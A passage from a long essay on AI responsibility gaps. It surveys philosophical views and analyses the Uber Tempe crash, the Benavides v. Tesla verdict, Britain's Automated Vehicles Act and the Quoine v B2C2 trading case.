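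However, a legal system that can assign liability without control has not necessarily done so for software. The English statement found limits on vicarious and strict product liability, so a victim in England may still face a liability gap until Parliament changes the law.

Marino and Tamburrini's reply addresses compensation rather than moral responsibility. They show that the family can get its money without finding out whether anyone did wrong, but the child's parents may still want to know this after Sony has paid. Compensation may be all anyone wants for a broken lamp, but people who have suffered a serious injury usually want more than money.

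### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that the other three can arise even when a system does not learn.

Suppose a city uses an agent to review housing benefit, and the agent wrongly stops a family's payments. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the error, there is a culpability gap, the gap Matthias had in mind. If the official handling the case cannot tell the family why the payments stopped, there is a moral accountability gap, because people normally owe each other reasons for what they do. If the city cannot explain the decision to its citizens, perhaps because a private contractor keeps the software secret, there is a public accountability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention contractors for American states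 who could not or would not explain failures in welfare systems.

The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before any harm occurs. It exists when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. The contractor's engineers might believe that their job is to process claims quickly and that wrongful refusals are somebody else's concern.

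Compensating the family would not explain what happened, and a clear record of the agent's steps could explain it without compensating them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough, and against relying on technical remedies alone. They propose designing for meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons.

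The gap in active responsibility seems different in kind from the others. An engineer who ignores an obvious duty has done something wrong, and so can be the culprit that the culpability gap lacks. This also suggests that a profession can shrink the culpability gap by defining its duties more clearly before release, because fewer people can then say later that they had no reason to check.

Other philosophers accept the culpability gap but think it harmless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. The same could be true of robots if their makers reduced the risk as far as was technically feasible and protected each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know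 what reasonable precautions are. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but it is disputed whether anyone can set comparable ones for AI. The reply is fair, though it makes the gap look temporary, because engineers also needed time, and some collapses, to develop standards for bridges.

### Whether anything is missing

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. Danaher summarises Tigard's argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace harm caused by a machine to people who are responsible for it, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, the demand for somebody to blame was mistaken, and again there is no gap. More controversially, Tigard suggests that some machines could bear some kinds of responsibility.

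The second half of the argument is too hasty. Kiener observes in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but nobody thinks anyone should be. A robot dog is different because a company designed it, sold it and put it in a room with a child. It is reasonable to expect somebody to answer for that, even if nobody deserves blame.

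Kiener also thinks there is no gap, but he gives the opposite reason, that too many people are responsible. He uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he had taken care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person has it, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

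In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are the testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed.

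Kiener admits that this leaves a practical problem, because victims can't question everyone and picking a few people would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to answer, which would give the victims permission to turn to that person without treating them unjustly.

Like Marino and Tamburrini, Kiener sets aside the control requirement by changing what responsibility involves. On his account, responsible people owe an explanation instead of compensation, which is closer to what the injured child's parents want. He also doubts that we would still need to blame people once they reliably answered for the harm they caused, except where their answers revealed fault. But explanations may not be able to replace blame so fully, because "We did our best" is worth more from a lorry driver who has to live with the accident than from one engineer among many.

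### Gaps that may be worth having

Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when a choice is tragic, meaning that moral obligations conflict and every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, make it themselves and live with the guilt, or hand it to someone else. Handing it to another person only moves the distress. A machine does not suffer, so delegating to one could spare everybody that distress, but only if we do not then look for a human to blame.

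Danaher limits the claim to choices that are really tragic and to systems that are reliable and take account of the competing values. He adds that people should not delegate so much that they lose the ability to make moral decisions.

An objection drawn from Ezio Di Nucci's work is that hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget between treatments are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves, because they chose to settle the matter that way. Danaher answers that choosing a fair arbitrator is a different act from making the arbitrator's decision, and can be blameless even when the decision is painful. He adds that it was unfair to blame people for tragic choices in the first place.

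A more worrying objection is that companies will use the argument to avoid blame. Danaher discusses Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its systems after its tools offered advertisers antisemitic categories. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and social insurance funds to compensate people if delegating it causes serious unexpected harm.

Danaher's argument is plausible for decisions about ventilators, but it is of little use to most owners of software agents, because choosing a flight to Lisbon or getting someone into a fitness class isn't a tragic choice. He would also let a machine conceal how it weighed the competing values, since a visible calculation brings the burden back. A hospital would find that hard to defend to a patient who wanted to know why it had cut their treatment.

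### The decision to release

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argue in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2014) that an agent's complexity cannot by itself create a responsibility gap. If a gap appears, it will be because people decided to release agents without knowing how they would behave and without practices that make someone responsible. People may be unable to predict each action, but they can still judge whether an agent is reliable enough for its task.

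Johnson and Noorman treat an agent as a system of people and software. For example, engineers must test a hospital robot, the hospital must train the staff who operate it, and the people who buy it must check that it fits the hospital's procedures. Johnson and Noorman want designers to assign such duties early, because it may be too late to add a monitor or a stop button later.

They also quote a principle from Abe Mamdani and Jeremy Pitt that is stricter than anything Maes had proposed for users. Under this principle, an owner does not have to approve each of an agent's actions but takes responsibility for "all possible behaviour" while the agent acts on the owner's behalf.

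Matthias could accept part of this. He, too, said society must choose whether to use learning machines, although he thought giving them up was unrealistic. He also allowed that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers. But he insisted that this differed from being responsible for what a particular lift did on a particular day.

I think the disagreement is about whether responsibility for taking a risk extends to the harm that results. It plainly does when the risk was reckless. Someone who throws a bottle from a balcony cannot predict whom it will hit, but nobody accepts that as an excuse. The answer is less clear when a developer tested an agent properly, limited what it could do and had good reason to release it. It would be unfair to blame the developer for releasing the agent, so it would also be unfair to blame them for the harm. Matthias's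 responsibility gap remains only in these cases, and there are fewer of them than he supposed.

Mamdani and Pitt's principle avoids the difficulty by assigning all responsibility to the owner. That makes sense for an owner who can inspect and restrict the agent, but it seems harsh on someone who rents an assistant by the month and can neither examine the model nor change it.

### The argument applied to software agents

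Unlike Matthias's lift, the language model inside a present-day agent usually stays fixed between releases, so a developer can test the version customers will use. But the agent still reads new web pages, remembers its user's habits and chooses its own steps, and no test covers all the combinations.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument directly to such agents. The developer, the deployer and the user each lack complete control. The agent's behaviour may combine the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own output and what tools and other agents return. Courts cannot convict the agent, so it may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. This is a harder case for Marino and Tamburrini, because serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and making a company pay compensation does not show that anyone had such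 a state of mind. But responsibility does not require complete control, as Porter noted, and a user who asks for something illegal has the intent a court would need to find.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes a narrower version, the "proxy gap", which arises when an agent represents a user but is independent enough to weaken the user's knowledge and control. Suppose an assistant answers a colleague's e-mail in its user's name and promises a report by Friday. The colleague will hold the user to the promise, even though the user may not know about it.

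Several recent replies trace the problem to people and organisations. Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the gap* (2025), argues that the supposed gap is either the familiar problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute that no one of them seems responsible, or a matter of group responsibility. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects to the word "agent", much as Shneiderman did in 1997, because it makes the machine seem responsible and hides the institutions behind it. On this account, a system that reaches its goal in an unexpected way has not adopted a goal of its own.

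*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent into parts and makes each part responsible for what it accepts from the others. The language model recommends a step, the coordinating program is responsible for accepting the recommendation, and a tool is responsible for allowing access. This is useful for finding where a failure happened. But the responsibility is causal, and a calendar program can't apologise or pay, so somebody still has to connect each part to the person who configured it.

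Ordinary people seem to find the causes easier to identify than the philosophers do. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm, even though the developer was far removed from it. Including the developer lowered their causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. When the researchers separated the language model from the part that acts, participants saw the acting part as the more important cause. People can think that someone caused a harm without blaming them, but these judgements suggest that juries may be quite ready to hold the company responsible, and not only the user.

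In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), Mateescu asks what should be in place before anything goes wrong. He starts from organisations, where managers who delegate a task redistribute responsibility but don't remove it. His conditions for legitimate delegation to an agent largely match the four powers of user control, but he adds that the user must have authorised the delegation and kept enough practical skill to judge the work. For example, someone who hasn't booked a trip themselves for five years may no longer notice a bad fare.

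Mateescu's conditions make Matthias's argument less threatening because, under them, control is something people can build or neglect. If a developer sells an agent with no spending limit and no usable record, the developer has partly caused the user's lack of control and can hardly use it as an excuse.

All of these replies work only if a person or organisation can be identified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers autonomous agents that may have no human operator, and whose "manufacturer" may be a scattered group of programmers, none of whom knows much about how the agent is used. The maxim about benefits and burdens does not help if no one can find out who benefits. Johnson and Noorman would point out that somebody must have started such an agent, but a victim who cannot trace that person has nobody to question or sue.

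## The supervised self-driving car and blame for the person at the wheel

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible when a learning machine caused harm. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was an obvious person to hold responsible. She was sitting in the driver's seat, and Uber was paying her to take over if the software failed.

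Uber had developed the driving software, installed it in a Volvo XC90 and sent the car onto public roads, so the company was both developer and deployer. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The board investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign fault or liability.

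### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
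| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicts that she will either stay put or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
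| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its type and its recorded movements, and it discarded that record whenever it reclassified the object. Because it kept reclassifying Herzberg, it repeatedly lost the record of her movements. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

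Uber's engineers had also worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began, and in Tempe the car travelled about 60 feet during that second. After the wait, the car would brake up to its limit if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

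Uber had some reason to be cautious about sudden braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking contributed, but a car that brakes for imaginary obstacles endangers the people behind it. This danger explains the one-second wait better than it explains the failure to brake hard afterwards.

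Uber's design switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result, but a British testing organisation got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. Uber solved both conflicts after the crash, so switching off Volvo's emergency braking had not been the only option.

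### What Vasquez and her employer did

A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

Vasquez's streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. But the phone was out of the camera's view. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, her lawyers later said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber may deserve more of the blame, but she was not watching the road in either case.

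The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash, but Vasquez left herself about one second.

Uber had made such a lapse more dangerous. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors could check video of their operators but rarely did, and usually only after someone reported a problem. They still found 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

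The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People tend to monitor an automatic system less carefully when it seldom fails, a tendency called automation complacency, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less attentive. Uber had no safety division to consider such risks, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

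### Who faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. Polk returned the case to the first office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

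Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

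At the hearing, Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, which meant a crash would happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Both arguments could be right, because Uber could share the blame even if Vasquez failed at that job.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can play a similar role. The operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

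One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly the plane themselves. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers in Airbus aircraft. They stalled the plane, and neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls. News reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on that model. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight, no matter how much of it the autopilot handles.

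Some operators escape this kind of blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to appear when an accident makes headlines immediately and an operator seems to have been able to prevent it.

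The Tempe crash meets both conditions. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The NTSB had not yet published even its preliminary findings about the software and the disabled brakes.

The obvious objection is that Vasquez was inattentive. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to use them. Her training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel. The Air France pilots misunderstood an emergency they were trying to control, whereas Vasquez missed one because she was looking elsewhere. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but this seems a little generous, because complacency explains a wandering mind better than it explains streaming a television show for a whole trip on public roads.

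The objection shows that Vasquez was not an innocent scapegoat, but her guilt does not rule out anyone else's. Volvo's brakes would probably have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez looking down, and a second operator might have. Uber also knew that some of its operators used their phones. Vasquez deserved blame for not watching, and so did Uber for running a test in which one person's failure to watch could easily kill someone.

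Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, so the idea of a crumple zone fits how punishment was distributed better than it fits her own conduct. Even as an account of punishment, it is incomplete, because Uber paid a settlement. Without Polk's reasons, it is also hard to tell whether prosecutors thought the company's decisions were not criminal or merely doubted that they could prove a crime.

### Tracking and tracing

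The Uber car had a person in the driver's seat, but no one had enough control over it. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners worried that a human might approve attacks without really controlling them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) defines the term by two conditions that can apply to any autonomous system.

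The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

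Neither condition requires anyone to steer, so a car with nobody in the driver's seat could meet both. Having a driver isn't enough either, since a car with one could still fail both.

In Tempe, the car's most important reason for action was to avoid hitting a person, wherever she chose to cross. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but for about the next four seconds it did not respond to that reason because its software could not recognise her as someone crossing the road. Its designers had not programmed it to expect people to cross there, although Uber trained its operators to expect this. At 1.2 seconds, the software identified the danger, but the design prioritised avoiding false alarms. At 0.2 seconds, there was still a good reason to brake hard, since a slower impact is less likely to kill, but the design gave that reason no weight.

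In one sense, the car did track its designers' reasons, because they wanted few false alarms and designed the braking accordingly. The tracking condition is therefore useful only if the "relevant" reasons are the ones that ought to count, which somebody has to decide.

Uber could reply that the car was never supposed to meet the condition alone, because Vasquez was there to respond when the car didn't. But then the system to judge is the car, Vasquez and Uber's supervision together. That system also failed, because it depended on Vasquez's attention and Uber almost never checked whether she was attentive.

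The tracing condition is harder to apply. Vasquez had three weeks of training and knew that her job was to intervene, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. That would satisfy a loose reading of the condition. But under that reading, a company could create meaningful human control simply by training someone to take the blame, so the condition would produce moral crumple zones instead of preventing them.

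A better reading is that responsibility lies with whoever was in a position to understand each decision that mattered. Vasquez could understand her duty to watch the road. The engineers could understand what would happen if she looked away during the one-second wait, and the managers could understand what they lost by removing the second operator. The head of operations, as acting safety manager, was in the best position to put these facts together. On this reading, several people at Uber share responsibility for the crash with Vasquez, so there is no responsibility gap, although it takes an investigation to identify anyone except the driver.

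This difficulty can encourage people to blame the driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who cannot find a legitimate target for their anger about a harm may look for a scapegoat.

### Dividing the blame by percentage

Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely than the Tempe prosecutors did. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

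In August 2025, a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

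Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The jury rejected the idea that a driver's inattention automatically excuses the company. It also avoided the opposite mistake of treating McGee as a mere victim of the technology. The 33 percent figure was a judgment, and another jury might have chosen 20 or 50.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The second point is weak because a company's misconduct can be very serious even when it bears only a third of the responsibility for a crash.

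U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) raises a broader worry that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Manufacturers need to know in advance what the law requires, but an industry's standard can lag behind a known danger. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, and well before McGee dropped his phone, the NTSB recommended that six makers of such systems, including Tesla, find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

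The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

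### Moving the duty before the crash

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before any crash happens, whereas a jury divides it years afterwards. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives.

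The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors generally cannot charge them with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge must still insure the car and make sure child passengers wear seat belts. If the car can't continue, it must issue a "transition demand" that gives the person enough time to take over, whereas in Tempe the only alert came a fifth of a second before impact. The user-in-charge's immunity ends when the time to take over runs out.

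Regulators can fine the company, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but the company does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false safety information, can be a crime. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

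The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both were in cars that needed a person to watch the road and so could not have qualified as self-driving. The law removes the moral crumple zone only for cars good enough to drive without a supervisor, so it remains in the cars where a supervisor's lapse is most likely to matter. A carmaker could therefore avoid the new duties by never seeking authorisation and continuing to say that the driver is in charge. The Act partly limits this by banning marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself.

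### From the car to the software agent

Mukherjee and Chang expect agents to create moral crumple zones too, and the situation resembles Tempe. A developer releases an agent that usually works, tells the user to check what it does, and cites that instruction when something goes wrong. The developer also decides whether the agent warns the user before a risky step and whether another safeguard catches what the user misses. As in Tempe, an investigation should examine those choices even if the user was careless.

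The most helpful difference between a car and a software agent is that the agent can wait. A booking assistant can hold the Lisbon ticket in its basket until the traveller has read the conditions, while a car travelling at 44 mph can't stop in the road for ten minutes while someone considers its next move. A developer who lets an agent pay without asking therefore has a weaker excuse than Uber's engineers, who had to balance the danger of braking against the danger of not braking. But an agent that does not pause can delete a thousand files before its user has read the first line of its report, which leaves the user with even less time to intervene than Vasquez had.

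Unlike Herzberg's death, many of an agent's mistakes can also be reversed. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup if it kept one, so users can reasonably supervise some tasks by checking a log afterwards.

Supervising several agents is harder than supervising one car. Vasquez had only one car to watch, and the prosecutor's case against her depended on that. Someone who runs six agents at once cannot give each one full attention, and has usually delegated the work in order to do something else. Test drivers are also trained, paid and clearly told to watch, whereas most users get a few lines of advice on a screen. Users may stop reading approval prompts for the same reason that Norman expected them to stop reading reports, so the prompts may be better at shifting blame to users than at giving them control.

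The British approach suggests that developers who sell an agent as fit to work unsupervised should answer for how it does the work. This rule would be harder to apply to agents than to cars. British law can compare a car with a careful and competent human driver, and roads have speed limits and signs. There is no comparable standard for an assistant that might book a flight and then rewrite a company's accounts. A regulator could more easily authorise an agent for one narrow task, such as buying refundable tickets below a fixed price, than for whatever its user asks.

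## Currency trades and a Davos sponsorship, or when an agent's deal binds its owner

An agent can cost its owner money by making a bad deal, even if nobody is injured. If the owner can cancel the deal, the other party loses the gain they expected, so a court has to consider that party's expectations as well as the owner's control. A leading case on such deals began in Singapore on 19 April 2017, when one program sold cryptocurrency to another for about 250 times the market price while nobody was watching.

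### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The facts come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program set these offers using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English trading firm, also made markets there, using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone.

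Boonen's program worked out its prices from the 20 best orders already on the exchange, and would have stopped if there were too few. Boonen wanted it to run with little supervision, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a much higher figure, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin per ether, and then to 10. In April 2017, one ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the Quoter to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

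Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The exchange continually checked whether such borrowers could repay their loans, using this formula:

profit or loss = quantity borrowed × (opening price − closing price)

The closing price is what the borrower would have to pay to buy the ether back from the sellers then on the exchange. For example, a trader borrows 100 ether and sells it at 0.04 bitcoin each. Buying it back at the same price would produce no loss. If the cheapest sellers left on the exchange want 0.5 bitcoin each, the formula gives a loss of 46 bitcoin, even though ether still costs 0.04 everywhere else.

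As the orders ran out, the exchange's software calculated that Pulsar and Tomita could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them, taking the cheapest offers first, and eventually reached B2C2's fallback offers. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar and Tomita did not have that much, so their bitcoin balances went below zero.

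Boonen saw the trades early the next morning and sent Quoine an e-mail headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Under pressure from Pulsar, Quoine's chief technical officer cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back.

B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms called a filled order "irreversible". In March, Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that it had not given customers enough notice for the statement to become part of the contract.

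### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was that Pulsar and Tomita had bought the ether by mistake. One party's mistake does not usually undo a contract, so a shopper who overpays for a lamp is still bound by the sale. Under Singapore law, however, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake but did not, and behaved unconscionably.

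Both exceptions depend on what the seller knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened. In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge therefore asked what the programmer, Boonen, had known and intended when he wrote the relevant code. The judge compared trading software with a kitchen blender. We can ask the person who switches on a blender what they meant it to do, but the person who switches on trading software may have no idea why it behaves as it does.

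This makes sense for a deterministic program like B2C2's, which always gives the same output for the same input. The software could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so any plan to exploit other people's mistakes would have had to be his.

The judge found no such plan. Boonen knew that the exchange might run out of orders, but he thought a sale at the fallback price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The judge thought Boonen's choice of price was opportunistic but not sinister.

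Four of the five appeal judges reached the same result on the contract but changed the reasoning. They doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the buyers' error was to assume that the exchange would not break down, which is not an error about the price. The judges also extended the period that matters, from the writing of the code up to the trade. Otherwise, a trader could notice that an exchange was failing, leave the program running to profit from it, and truthfully say that nobody had planned this when writing the code.

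Critics of the trial judgment had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that he need only have the type of mistake in mind. The court asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

The ruling entitled B2C2 to the proceeds from Quoine. B2C2 had to claim them as damages because the trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, whose price had risen so much. Unless Quoine could recover the money from its two customers, it bore the loss. Quoine had botched the password change and could have capped the prices its software would pay, so responsibility followed control fairly closely, although the court reached that result by asking what B2C2's programmer knew.

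### The judge who would have cancelled the trades

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the contracts were not void, but thought a court could set them aside on grounds of fairness. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Such a trader, seeing sales at 250 times the market price, would have realised immediately that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's e-mail showed that he had realised it. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

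Mance argued that the majority's test is nearly impossible to meet, because the programmer would have to foresee the particular breakdown or believe that nobody could ever accept the price except by mistake. A vague idea that markets sometimes do strange things would not be enough.

He also thought that Quoine's carelessness should not decide the case, because the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through the cable connecting the exchange to the Quoter, and courts would still need a rule for them.

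The majority's best argument is that everyone had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. A court that asks what they would have agreed to face to face gives them that right anyway.

Cancelling trades can also do more harm than it seems to. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance mentioned these sales but did not weigh them, because nobody had argued that they prevented cancellation. When programs resell what they buy within moments, a seller who has to return the proceeds the next day may no longer have them.

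For these 13 trades, Mance's answer seems fairer, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But his test requires judges to decide when a remarkable bargain becomes an obvious error, which is easy at 250 times the market price but much harder at twice that price.

### When nobody wrote the price

The trial judge expected the law to develop further, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) commented that the case might have been much harder to resolve if B2C2's software had set its own price limits.

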